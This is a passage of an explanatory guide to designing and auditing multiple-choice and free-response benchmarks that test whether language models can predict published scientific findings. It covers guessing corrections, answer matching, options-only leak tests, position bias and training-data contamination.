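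Balepur and colleagues suggest borrowing negative marking from education, along with two methods that give credit for partial knowledge. In *probability scoring*, the test-taker states their confidence in each option, so the person torn between A and B on the lamp item would put 50% on each. In *elimination scoring*, that person would cross out only C and D. Exams for people rarely use such methods, partly because they can make students anxious, but Balepur and colleagues think it's fine to stress a language model.

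All of these methods change what a sensible test-taker does, so the instructions have to explain the scoring. Otherwise, a model that guesses may be following the usual rule that a blank earns nothing. The people who provide the human baseline need the same explanation, because comparing their scores with the model's would be worthless if only one side knew about the penalty.

### The same question without its options

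Removing the answer options stops a model from guessing among them. Sehwag and colleagues tried this by rewriting SciPredict's multiple-choice questions as free-response questions about the same experiments. Accuracy dropped in essentially every model family, more steeply for some models than for others. They conclude that multiple-choice scores can overstate how well a model would do in a laboratory, where researchers usually want a prediction and have no list of answers to choose from. They also argue that the models depend on recognising a right answer, which is easier than producing one.

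The conclusion about overstatement is sound, but the one about recognition needs more evidence, because guessing alone would produce a drop. A model that knows 20% of the answers, and can produce them as well as it recognises them, scores 40% when it guesses the rest from four options it can't rule out, and 20% when there are no options. Evidence that recognition matters would be a free-response score that is lower than the multiple-choice score even after the correction for guessing.

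Removing the answer options also changes what some questions test. One SciPredict item asks which statement best describes how three copper catalysts speed up the breakdown of hydrogen peroxide at two temperatures. According to the key, at 0 °C one catalyst starts out slower than no catalyst but later overtakes it, while the other two are about equally fast. At 36 °C all three help, in a particular order of effectiveness. Nobody would give all of these details unprompted, so the difficulty of a free-response version depends almost entirely on how many of them the marker requires. If a pass requires five details and a model has an independent 70% chance of getting each one right, it will pass about 17% of the time.

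When a finding has several parts, marking an answer only as right or wrong doesn't show how many parts it got right. A SciPredict task about dopamine and fear in mice, which was free response from the start, has seven marking criteria covering two manipulations of two brain regions. SciPredict scores each written answer only as right or wrong, so a model that got six of the seven effects right could receive the same score as one that got none. Publishing the share of criteria each answer met would show the difference between them.

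Removing the options doesn't always prevent lucky guesses. The earlier lamp item, which asks only about the time taken to fall asleep, has three sensible answers whether or not the builder prints them. A model that guesses "about as long" is about as likely to be right as it would be with three options. Numerical questions have the same weakness if the accepted range is wide. For one SciPredict task about tendon repair in rats, the accepted difference between two groups is 4 to 6 points on a tissue-damage scale. Someone who guessed a whole number from 0 to 9 at random would be right three times in ten, more often than on a four-option item. A builder should work out a chance level for free-response and numerical tasks too, for instance by scoring a program that always gives the most common kind of answer.

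### From choosing a cloning step to designing the whole procedure

LAB-Bench's cloning questions show why a biologist might prefer questions without answer options. Molecular cloning means cutting and joining pieces of DNA so that a cell will copy them, and the questions described realistic laboratory situations. Models could get some of them right by ruling out the wrong answers, without working through the procedure. Laurent and colleagues note that models' performance on these questions rose steadily past the human level, and that each question tested only a narrow aspect of its scenario.

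The replacement in LABBench2 requires a complete cloning plan, including the DNA, the enzymes and every step, and a program simulates the plan to check whether it would work. LABBench2 tests primer design in a similar way. Primers are short pieces of DNA that mark out a stretch to copy. Many designs are valid, so the program simulates copying with the model's primers instead of comparing them with a stored answer. Simulation eliminates distractors and disputes about wording, but it requires a reliable simulator. A simulator good enough to settle most published findings would make the original experiments unnecessary.

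A model can guess on a free-response question by listing several possible answers, one of which may be right. Laurent and colleagues saw this with questions about mistakes in laboratory protocols, where models tend to suggest several changes, so their instructions ask for a single important error. Free-response questions about findings need a similar rule. Otherwise, a model could predict that the lamps "may delay sleep or have little effect" and get credit either way.

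Scores on LABBench2 were between 26 and 46 percentage points lower than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the type of task. Laurent and colleagues list the switch from multiple choice to open answers as only one of the reasons for the drop. They also wrote mostly new questions, used longer protocols, and often made models find the source paper or read a file.

### Why CUSP's free-response scores are weaker evidence

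On CUSP, GPT-5.4 picked the published approach 79.2% of the time when given four to choose from, but scored only 3.3 out of 10 for *alignment* when it had to propose its own. Wu and colleagues conclude that models are better at producing plausible approaches than at anticipating the one scientists will use.

That may be true, but we can't conclude it from these numbers, because the task and the scoring changed along with the format. Choosing among four approaches is a narrower task than inventing one, and a model could propose an excellent method that no laboratory has published. The prompts can also contain different hints, as they did for the opioid question. Sehwag and colleagues at least kept the experiment fixed when they removed the options.

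The two scales don't match either. An alignment score of 3.3 out of 10 doesn't mean that 33% of the proposals were right. It's also unclear what the score measures, because the paper's methods section defines alignment as how directly a proposal addresses the stated problem, while a table in the supplement defines it as a match with the paper's actual method. An effective proposal that used a different method could score high under the first definition and low under the second.

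The language model GPT-5.4-mini scored the answers. Wu and colleagues compared its overall scores with those of three people on 60 answers and found a correlation of 0.34. The scores differed by only 0.75 points out of 10 on average, but a model can achieve that by giving nearly every answer a middling score if the people do the same. All 60 answers came from GPT-4o and GPT-OSS, so the check provides little evidence about how GPT-5.4-mini scores answers from GPT-5.4, a model in its own family.

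Two other results suggest that the scale is hard to interpret. From Llama 3.3 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, multiple-choice accuracy rises from 43.4% to 69.9%, but alignment rises only from 2.23 to 2.31. The stronger model may be no better at foreseeing what scientists will do, but a marker that can't tell a close match from a distant one would produce the same pattern. When Wu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 search the web with no date limit, so that it could find the published papers, its multiple-choice accuracy on a sample of 500 events rose from 84% to 96%, while its overall free-response score rose only from 5.1 to 5.7. This may be partly due to a rule that denies credit to proposals containing information from after the cutoff, but even so, a score of 5 evidently doesn't mean that the model is halfway to knowing the answer.

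A fairer comparison would give the model each multiple-choice question without its options, ask for one approach, and have a marker decide whether it matches the published one. Readers could then compare the percentage of matches with the corrected multiple-choice score.

### Grading a free answer against the published one

Chandak and colleagues recommend *answer matching*, in which a second language model compares each free answer with a reference. They checked the method against human markers on questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Even small recent models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Models that marked without a reference did much worse, and multiple-choice results were also a much poorer guide to which free answers people would accept. Several models changed rank when answer matching replaced multiple choice.

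That is a strong case for questions with short, definite answers. Balepur and colleagues add that free answers are closer to how people use these systems. From an analysis of ChatGPT conversations, they estimate that at most 7.2% of requests ask for something like judging or comparing answers. A test with options may still match real use in research, because a laboratory often has a short list of experiments or explanations and wants to know which is most promising.

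The builder also has to find questions that work without options. Balepur and colleagues point out that a question beginning "Which of these best..." can't be answered without its options, and many items built from published findings take that form. The finished lamp item is easy to convert to an open question because its answer is one word. The hydrogen peroxide item is harder to convert, and a builder would do better to split it into several short questions.

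Marking errors also change the score, and they distort low scores the most. If the marker accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, a model with a true score of 80% would get 77%, but one with a true score of 20% would get 23%, because it gives many more wrong answers that the marker could accept. On a benchmark as hard as SciPredict, even a small rate of false acceptances could change scores by more than the gap between two models.

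Sehwag and colleagues marked the answers with Gemini 3 Pro, then again with GPT-5.2, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. This is reassuring about the choice of marker, but both models could be too generous in the same way, and only a comparison with human markers can rule that out. A builder should have specialists mark at least a hundred answers, including plenty that the model rejected, and publish how often the model wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers. The builder should also keep the original answers, since the company behind the marking model may withdraw it and a replacement could change every score.

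Multiple choice avoids all of this, so it is worth keeping for some purposes. A sensible compromise is to publish the main score with options and run a few hundred of the same items without them. If the free-response score is close to the corrected multiple-choice score, the test-taker probably isn't relying on the options to find the answers.

### Forecasting the size of an effect

Some researchers ask for a number instead of a choice between options or a written answer. Vivalt, for example, asked models to predict the size of effects in planned economics studies. She measured the forecasts in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the outcome varies from person to person. If the time that nurses take to fall asleep had a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the lamps' effect of 11 minutes would be 0.55 standard deviations. A forecast of 9 minutes would be off by 0.1 standard deviations,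 and a forecast of 30 minutes by 0.95. On a multiple-choice item, both forecasts would count as "longer" and earn the same point.

There are no distractors to write or eliminate, but the score still needs something to play the part of the chance level. Most effects in economics are small, so a program that always predicts zero will rarely be far off. Vivalt compares the models with that program and with one that always predicts the average effect in the other papers. These are the results for 862 questions from 21 papers that first appeared in May 2026 or later:

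| Forecaster | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Lower error is better, and squaring gives large misses the most weight. GPT-6 Astra's squared error is 47% lower than the error from always predicting zero. Its median miss was 0.053 standard deviations, against 0.082 for predicting the average of the other papers. The 0.053 figure would look more impressive without these comparisons.

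Some of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the studies' results. When Vivalt subtracted an estimate of that noise, using the 538 questions that had the necessary figures, GPT-6 Astra's error fell to 0.0145, while the error from always predicting zero stayed at 0.038. Multiple-choice scores have no comparable adjustment for answer keys based on chance results.

Vivalt also asked for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges did so about 80% of the time, and they tended to be wider for effects that were harder to predict. A laboratory can therefore use the width of a range to judge how much to trust a prediction, which it can't do with a letter from A to D.

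Most questions drafted for this format have to be discarded. Language models drew up 14,103 questions from the plans for 39 studies. Only 5,307 matched a result in the finished papers, 3,171 had the information needed to convert the result into standard deviations, and 1,459 passed the remaining checks. Many findings, such as which protein a drug binds to, also have no natural size to forecast. Vivalt points to work by Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) that predicts effects in survey experiments, mostly in psychology and political science. Both projects come from fields in which researchers routinely compare a treated group with an untreated one and report the difference. The lamp study would fit the format well, unlike CUSP's question about how to make a safer opioid.

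## Testing whether the options give the answer away

In a multiple-choice item, one option comes from a real study and somebody made up the others, and that difference can give the answer away. Numerical forecasts avoid this problem because they have no options. Reviewers catch some clues in the options by reading them, and a builder can measure such clues by hiding the stem and counting how often a model still picks the correct option.

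### Six cues in one item

This version of the lamp item is bad on purpose:

> Researchers had 180 night-shift nurses sit beside either a bright lamp or a dim one during the last hour of each shift. Over six weeks they counted errors on a reaction-time task and measured sleep onset at home (the minutes each nurse took to fall asleep). How did the bright-lamp group compare with the dim-lamp group?
>
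> A. It was sharper and dropped off sooner.
> B. It made 18% fewer errors on the reaction-time task, although sleep onset appeared to be delayed by about 11 minutes.
> C. It was slower and lay awake for longer.
> D. It was sharper and slept just as before.

The key is B, and a test-taker could find it in at least six ways:

| Cue | How it marks option B | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Length | It has 20 words, and the others have 7 or 8. | Match the lengths. |
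| Precise numbers | Only B has any. | Remove them, or give every option one. |
| Hedging | Only B has "appeared" and "about". | Ask what the study measured, so that the key needs no hedge. |
| Wording shared with the stem | Only B repeats "errors", "reaction-time task" and "sleep onset". | Use the same terms in every option. |
| Being the option that the others vary | Three options have sharper nurses and two have a longer wait for sleep. Only B has both. | Use each half equally often. |
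| Sounding like a journal | Nobody writes "dropped off" in a results section. | Write all the options in one voice. |

With the same stem, the repaired options are:

> A. Fewer errors, and a longer time to fall asleep.
> B. Fewer errors, and a shorter time to fall asleep.
> C. More errors, and a longer time to fall asleep.
> D. More errors, and a shorter time to fall asleep.

The key is now A. Published findings tend to be positive, so "fewer errors" is still a slightly better guess. Swapping the two groups in a random half of such items removes this clue too.

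Unequal option lengths can distort scores in either direction. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that models that read images as well as text favoured longer options even when they were wrong. Accuracy rose steeply when the key was the longest option and dropped sharply when it was shorter. The bias was smaller in stronger models but still present. A builder who shortens every key as a precaution would therefore make the test harder for reasons unrelated to science.

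Benchmarks about new discoveries may have a seventh cue, novelty. A model asked to write rival approaches will tend to produce well-known ones, while the published approach is new. In the opioid item that Wu and colleagues print from CUSP, all three distractors were strategies that pharmacologists had already discussed, so a test-taker who picked the least familiar option would have done better than GPT-5.4. One item is weak evidence, but a builder could easily check for the pattern by asking a specialist to mark the most familiar options across a few dozen items.

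### Running the test with the stem hidden

For four-option items, the procedure is as follows.

1. Replace the stem with a note that the question is missing, and ask for the option most likely to be correct. Change nothing else.
2. Use the strongest models that the benchmark will score, including at least one from a different company than the model that wrote the options.
3. Show each item four times, with the key in each position once and the distractors in the same relative order.
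4. Average the four results for each item, then average over items, and compare the total with 25%. With 400 items the margin of error is at most about 4 points. Showing an item four times doesn't make it four items.
5. Score some simple rules on the same items, such as picking the longest option, the one with the most numbers or hedges, the one that shares most words with the other options, or the most favourable result.
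6. Read every item that a model gets right in all four positions. Random guessing would manage that about once in 256 items.

The rules in step 5 show what to fix. If "pick the longest" scores 40%, the builder should start with the lengths of the options. The test can't detect one of the six cues, wording that an option shares with the stem, because the stem is hidden. To check for that cue, a program has to count the words each option shares with the stem.

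Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, vary the first step by replacing every token of the question with a mask, which keeps the prompt's layout unchanged. They also run a useful reverse check, replacing the distractors with the names of unrelated cities, which should make the key obvious. If models still miss it, the question may be ambiguous or the key may be wrong, so someone should review the item.

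Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models that are now old (Llama 2, Falcon, Mixtral and Phi-2) the options without the questions on three benchmarks of school science, exam knowledge and everyday common sense. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model beat a program that always chose the most common correct letter, by as much as 33 percentage points. The models did best on HellaSwag, the common-sense benchmark, where Llama 2 reached 58.5%. HellaSwag was the only one of the three in which people had written the correct answers and a model had written the wrong ones. A benchmark builder who pastes in a paper's concluding sentence and asks a model for three alternatives also mixes human and model writing in this way. It's safer to reduce the finding to a bare note and have one writer turn the note and the competing answers into options.

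The team also showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. A model that accepted the key and one distractor got half a point, the average score from guessing between them. On the two exam benchmarks, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, so they must have been comparing options. A benchmark builder can use the same test to find what gives the answer away. If accuracy stays high when the options appear one at a time, the clue is in the key itself, perhaps a number or a hedge. If accuracy falls to chance, the clue is in how the options relate, as when three of them are variations on the fourth.

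Asking a model once may also understate how much the options reveal. The small model that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options got 23% on MMLU-Pro before that training and 41% after it. The higher score measures the clues that the options contain, and the lower one is closer to what an ordinary test-taker will find. The trained model also got 39% on MMLU, and 61% on an imitation of MMLU for which a language model wrote every question and option from documents. Of the three benchmarks, the imitation is the most like one that an automated pipeline would make from papers.

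### When a favourite position looks like a leak

Many models favour one position in the list when they don't know the answer. Suppose a model ignores the options completely and picks A 10% of the time, B 20%, C 30% and D 40%. If the builder happened to put the key at D in half of 100 items, at B and C in 20 each and at A in 10, the model can expect this many correct answers:

> (0.10 × 10) + (0.20 × 20) + (0.30 × 20) + (0.40 × 50) = 31

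The builder would see 31%, six points above chance, and might start hunting for cues that don't exist.

Moving the key through the four positions solves the problem. If the model's choice has nothing to do with content, its accuracy with the key at D is just the rate at which it picks D, and the same goes for the other positions. Those four rates add up to 100%, so the four accuracies must as well, and their average is 25% however lopsided the habit. A second model below has the same habit, but a cue gives it the key on a fifth of the items:

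| Position of the key | Habit only | Habit, plus a cue on a fifth of items |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 28% |
| B | 20% | 36% |
| C | 30% | 44% |
| D | 40% | 52% |
| Sum | 100% | 160% |
| Average | 25% | 40% |

The correction for guessing turns the second model's 40% back into the right figure: (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, did this with 400 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal-court judges. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the last position 45% of the time and the first 8%. With the questions hidden, it found 12% of the correct answers when they came first and 65% when they came last. Its accuracies for the four positions added up to 143%, an average of about 36%, so it was also using the options' content. Amazon's Nova Pro had a weaker position bias and a sum of 109%, which is within the range of chance.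 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had almost no position bias and a sum of 201%, so it found half the correct answers without seeing the questions.

If four runs are impractical, a builder can estimate the score the habit alone would give, as in the 31-point calculation above, and subtract it from the model's score. Ovcharov's best example is Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, which scored 29.2% with the questions hidden. That appears to be above chance, but the model answered A on 92% of the items, and A was correct on 29%, so the habit alone would give 28.7%.

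### Why removing the leaky questions didn't work

Ovcharov's full set has 11,990 questions, which the Ukrainian commission that examines judges publishes with its official answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, received only the options for each question, in eight random orders. It picked the official answer 38.3% of the time. It did so in all eight orders for 1,419 questions, while guessing would produce none.

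Crude cues explain little of this. Choosing the option with the most words scores 30.1%, always choosing A scores 28.9%, and choosing the longest option scores 27.8%. The distractors seem to be recognizable as incorrect statements of the law. For example, one question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor replaces "minor" with "various". Anybody who remembers the Civil Code can reject that distractor without reading the question.

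One remedy is to remove the questions that a model can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov dropped every question that Haiku got right in at least five of the eight option orders, which left 8,128. Without seeing the questions, Haiku scored 20.4% on those, which is below chance because the filter keeps questions on which Haiku tends to pick a wrong answer. GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. Of the eighteen models not used in the filtering, these two and two others scored well above what favoring certain answer positions would produce, and the other fourteen were within about 3 points of that level. The filter therefore worked fairly well for weaker models but failed for the models whose scores get the most attention.

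The exam had been public since July 2024, so the strong models might have been remembering it. To test this, Ovcharov hid one distractor from each question and asked the models to reproduce it, since they couldn't work out an examiner's invented wording from the law. The models reproduced it nearly word for word in fewer than one case in ten, and they were no better at finding the correct answer on those questions than on the others. These results don't rule out memory, but it looks like a poor explanation for a score of 50%.

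Filtering also failed with HellaSwag. Other researchers had filtered it to make GoldenSwag, on which models did worse when they saw only the options. But after training on GoldenSwag's options, Chandak and colleagues' small model picked the right one 93% of the time, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

To improve the distractors, Ovcharov then replaced the examiners' wrong answers with correct answers to other questions in the same branch of law. On 197 questions, Sonnet's accuracy without seeing the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. The new distractors resembled one another, which left the correct answer as the odd one out, and Sonnet avoided it. Ovcharov calls the new set just as exploitable as the old one, because a test-taker could reverse Sonnet's choice. That overstates the problem, because someone who ruled out Sonnet's pick and guessed among the other three options would score 27.7%,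 barely above chance. But a test-taker who noticed that the correct answer was usually the odd one out could do far better, so a score well below chance is still a reason to rewrite the options.

Ovcharov did find a set that passed, a collection of Swiss law exam questions called LEXam. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each scored 22.8% on it with the stem hidden. Its options are pointers such as "i and iii", which refer to statements listed in the stem, and Ovcharov concludes that this format is immune. That conclusion is too strong, because hiding the stem also hid the statements, so the test couldn't have detected a cue inside them. A better test would hide only the question and leave the statements visible. If an item's options give the answer away, moving its four findings into the stem and offering "i", "ii", "iii" and "iv" as options can't be relied on to fix it.

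### What carries over to research findings

All of this concerns law, so the 51.5% shouldn't be quoted as an estimate for science benchmarks. A legal option such as "A child under 14 may perform minor everyday transactions" is true in Ukraine whatever the question was, whereas "Fewer errors, and a longer time to fall asleep" is neither true nor false until the question names the study. Items whose options are short, matched outcomes of this second kind should give the answer away much less. CUSP's options are closer to the legal ones, because each describes a complete scientific approach that a reader can judge without the question.

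The position correction carries over unchanged because it doesn't depend on the subject. The reason the filter failed also carries over, since a filter can only remove clues that the filtering model can detect. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer questions will survive. In a forward-looking benchmark, however, some findings are easy to guess from the options because anyone in the field would expect them. A filter removes those along with the badly written items, leaving a test made up of surprising findings. Using the results to decide which items to rewrite is better than removing them.

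Few such tests have been published for science items, and most of them hide something other than the stem. *SciCustom* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assembles science tests to order. It takes questions and answers from existing datasets, and a language model adds the distractors. Gu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the options and a simplified question, without the supporting scientific context. It scored 22%, which they describe as close to random guessing. This is some evidence that the distractors don't contain crude cues. But the model saw part of the question, so 22% isn't an options-only accuracy, and the items weren't built from the conclusions of papers. Gu and colleagues also don't report the accuracy with the context restored. If that was low too, the items may have been too hard or too faulty for any clue to help.

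Other projects hide the data or the picture. In BaisBench, AI agents analyse experimental data to answer multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from biology papers. *HeurekaBench* (2026), which introduces a competing benchmark, reports that GPT-5, without the data, got 53% of BaisBench's questions right and 35% of HeurekaBench's. GPT-5 could still read the questions, so it may have used its knowledge of biology instead of clues in the options. For *MicroVQA* (2025), a set of questions about microscope images, a program gives a model each item without the image and rewrites the item if the model gets it right. That is sensible, but it has the same weakness as Ovcharov's filter, because a stronger model may find clues that the first one missed.

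Neither CUSP nor SciPredict reports an options-only score. A second language model reviewed CUSP's distractors, and Sehwag and colleagues had experts review SciPredict's, but neither review measured how well a test-taker could do with the options alone. If GPT-5.4 scored 60% on CUSP with the stem hidden, much more of its 79.2% could come from clues in the options than if it scored 27%. Luo and colleagues ran the closest equivalent on BrainBench, a control in which models saw only the altered sentences.

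Benchmarks outside science have this problem too. For BenchMarker, Balepur and colleagues surveyed 39 papers that introduced multiple-choice benchmarks and found that 23% reported no quality control of any kind. An options-only run needs no experts and takes an afternoon, so it is hard to see why anyone would publish a new benchmark without one.

### Is a good guess a fault?

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that it is too harsh to count every correct answer given without the stem against the item, as we have done so far. They gave twelve models only the options from three exam benchmarks, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on grade-school science. They then read 180 of the explanations that three of the models wrote before answering the science questions, and sorted them by strategy.

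Some explanations relied on silly cues, as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, or guessed what the question had been and answered that. When a model guessed the question and picked the right option, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it picked a wrong option. Reconstructing a question from its options takes some knowledge of the subject.

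A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. The researchers ran three checks for this, including planting an obvious cue to see whether the explanations mentioned it, and still treat the explanations only as soft evidence. They also found that longer reasoning added little to options-only accuracy. Ovcharov similarly found that when Sonnet couldn't see the legal question, asking it to reason step by step raised its score only from 34% to 39%, which could be chance. When it could see the question, its score rose from 74% to 81%.

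The argument is stronger for research findings than for exam questions. Suppose an option in the lamp item read "Nurses who sat by a bright lamp took longer to fall asleep at home." The option describes the experiment, so a reader would hardly need the stem. A sleep researcher would choose it over "fell asleep sooner" because light tends to keep people awake. This would not be cheating, because a forward-looking benchmark is supposed to reward that kind of judgement.

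If a model does nearly as well without the stem as with it, it isn't using the number of nurses, the six weeks or the choice of measurement, so nobody should cite its score as evidence that it can reason from an experiment's design to its result. The builder also needs to know how much of the options-only accuracy comes from knowledge and how much from the way the options are written, and there are several ways to find out.

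Items can be split into expected and surprising findings by having specialists predict each result from the stem and checking whether most of them were right. Knowledge of the field helps on expected findings and misleads on surprising ones, while a writing cue helps equally on both. For example, two models could each score 45% with the stem hidden, on a test where half the findings are surprising. If one gets 80% of the expected findings and 10% of the surprising ones, it is using knowledge of the field, but if the other gets 45% of each, the wording of the options is giving the answer away.

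One test is to replace the technical words in every option with invented ones, while keeping the numbers, hedges and lengths the same. For example, "fewer errors on the reaction-time task" becomes "fewer dovals on the premick task". The invented words have no meaning, so a model that still scores above 25%, the chance rate with four options, must be responding to how the options are written.

A builder can test whether a model relies on a cue in the options by removing the cue and running the item again. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger give the example of a school science question that asks what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers changed the engine to a gas stove, the model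 no longer found the correct answer. A model relying on chemistry would still have found it. The result on a single item could be luck, so a builder should make the same kind of edit to fifty or a hundred items.

A builder can also write items in pairs, so that test-takers have to read the question to score well. The repaired lamp item asks how the bright-lamp group compared with the dim-lamp group, and the key is "fewer errors, and a longer time to fall asleep". The second item asks how the dim-lamp group compared with the bright-lamp group. It has the same four options, but the key is now "more errors, and a shorter time to fall asleep". A test-taker who looks only at the options will choose the same answer both times and get at least one wrong. If a pair earns a point only when both answers are right, that test-taker scores zero, and someone guessing at random scores about 6%.

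In their 2024 paper, Balepur and colleagues recommend paired questions like these. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger assembled a set of 820 questions from existing common-sense benchmarks to test whether models rely on the options even when they can see the question. This is different from testing whether models can answer from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues make the same distinction about their own results, noting that a model able to exploit a shortcut doesn't necessarily use it when it sees the whole item.

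Pairs work for any finding that compares two groups, including most trials and many laboratory experiments. They don't work for CUSP's questions about which approach will succeed, because those have no second group to swap in. For these questions, the builder has to publish each model's options-only accuracy next to its ordinary score instead.

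## Keeping the published answer out of the model's reach

A model that has read the paper doesn't need clues in the options. Suppose the lamp study were real and had reached the public like this:

| Date | What appeared |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | A conference abstract with the main result |
| February 2026 | A preprint |
| 7 August 2026 | A press release from the university |
| 10 August 2026 | The journal article |
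| October 2026 | The benchmark, with the lamp item and its key, on a public website |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives that model a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. The journal article appeared after that date, which suggests GPT-6 Astra would have to predict the result, but the conference abstract had made the answer public five months before the cutoff. If the tester lets the model search the web, it could find all five documents, and the cutoff doesn't matter.

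### Dating a paper by its first appearance

The usual safeguard is to build items only from papers that came out after the model's cutoff, counting from the first day anyone could have read the finding. For BioStudyBench, Li and colleagues looked up each paper's preprint, online and print dates and used the earliest. This removed 95 candidates that had earlier preprints and would have passed if judged by journal date alone. Wu and colleagues applied a similar rule to CUSP, checking preprint servers and several databases of papers.

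A search like this would find the lamp preprint, but it could easily miss the conference abstract. It could also miss a doctoral thesis, a recorded talk or a preprint with a different title. For a few hundred items, someone can search the web for the researchers' names and the main finding, and note the earliest page that gives the result. It is better still to ask the researchers where the result first appeared.

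Databases also contain wrong dates. Li and colleagues found that some records gave 1 January 2026 when the real month and day were missing. If a paper from August has that date, a builder choosing new papers will exclude it, which does little harm. But a search tool limited to records from before June will return it, which could show the model the answer. Li and colleagues' tools therefore check every date again before returning a record.

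Li and colleagues reject the much easier method of using old papers and telling the model to answer as if it were still 2024. They cite two experiments from 2025. Gao and colleagues found that models told to do this still used later knowledge when it was causally relevant to the question, and Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that such instructions didn't stop models from recalling figures they had memorised.

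### What a stated cutoff leaves out

The date filter also depends on the developer's stated cutoff for the model, which is less exact than it looks. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure made under the EU's AI Act, says that web crawling ended around May 2026 and that some data came in as late as 6 August, five weeks into BioStudyBench's window of July to September. OpenAI doesn't specify what the August data was. It may have been conversations or tasks written by contractors, so this isn't evidence that GPT-6 Astra had read any of BioStudyBench's papers. But an April cutoff doesn't guarantee that the model hasn't seen a July paper, and Li and colleagues themselves say that published cutoffs can't rule out earlier exposure.

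Some developers give two cutoff dates for a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff", both January 2026. Only the training date is safe for filtering, because a model may have read a paper from a period it knows poorly. Wu and colleagues used a cutoff of January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of its training data. CUSP therefore treats events from February to July 2025 as unseen by the model, which may have read about them.

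SciPredict has the same problem. Sehwag and colleagues write that using papers from after 31 March 2025 ensures there is no leakage from training data. But they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained on data up to August 2025. The date filter therefore didn't rule out a leak, though any leak can't have helped much, since every model scored 26% or less.

The SciPredict filter no longer works at all for newer models. The table below gives the cutoffs that Li and colleagues list for the models they tested. CUSP events run to March 2026, and the last column shows how many months of them fall after each cutoff.

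| Model | Stated cutoff | Full months past SciPredict's threshold | Months of CUSP left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18 May 2026 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 | January 2026 | 10 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | December 2025 | 9 | 3 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | November 2025 | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | September 2025 | 6 | 6 |

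This also makes it hard to compare generations of models on a fixed benchmark. If Claude Opus 5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on SciPredict, it might be better at predicting experiments, or its training data might include more of the papers.

### When the items themselves go online

Sehwag and colleagues put SciPredict on GitHub, and Wu and colleagues put CUSP on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Publishing the questions and answers lets other people find errors in the answer keys, but it puts each question next to its answer on sites where AI companies may collect training data. OpenAI lists datasets from public repositories among GPT-6 Astra's training sources. OpenAI may also train on individuals' ChatGPT conversations, depending on their privacy settings, so a researcher who pastes items into a personal account could leak them.

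One safeguard is a *canary string*, an unusual sequence of characters placed in every file of the benchmark so that developers can find those files and leave them out of training. It works only if developers look for the string and everyone who copies the items copies it too.

How much a leak helps depends on how often the model sees it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) planted benchmark questions in the training data of a small model. Four repetitions inflated the model's accuracy on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 repetitions inflated it by 19 points. A single stray copy of a benchmark may therefore raise the score very little, at least for a model that small. But larger models generally memorise more easily, and a finding that makes the news can appear on hundreds of pages.

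### Comparing scores on either side of the cutoff

If a model has memorised papers, its accuracy should drop on questions based on papers published after its training cutoff. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to programming and mathematics problems from two websites. They found that GPT models' success rates varied with a problem's release date and its popularity on GitHub, which they considered strong evidence of contamination.

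CUSP allows the same comparison for four models. The margins below are rough because they are based on the assumption that the multiple-choice items fall before and after each cutoff in the same proportion as CUSP's yes-or-no questions.

| Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Change in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 79.2% | −3.8 | ±3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.2% | 69.9% | −6.3 | ±3 |
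| DeepSeek R1 | 61.9% | 58.9% | −3.0 | ±4 |
| GPT-OSS | 49.7% | 46.6% | −3.1 | ±4 |

The drops for DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS could be due to chance. Free-response scores changed by less than 0.1 on a ten-point scale for all four models.

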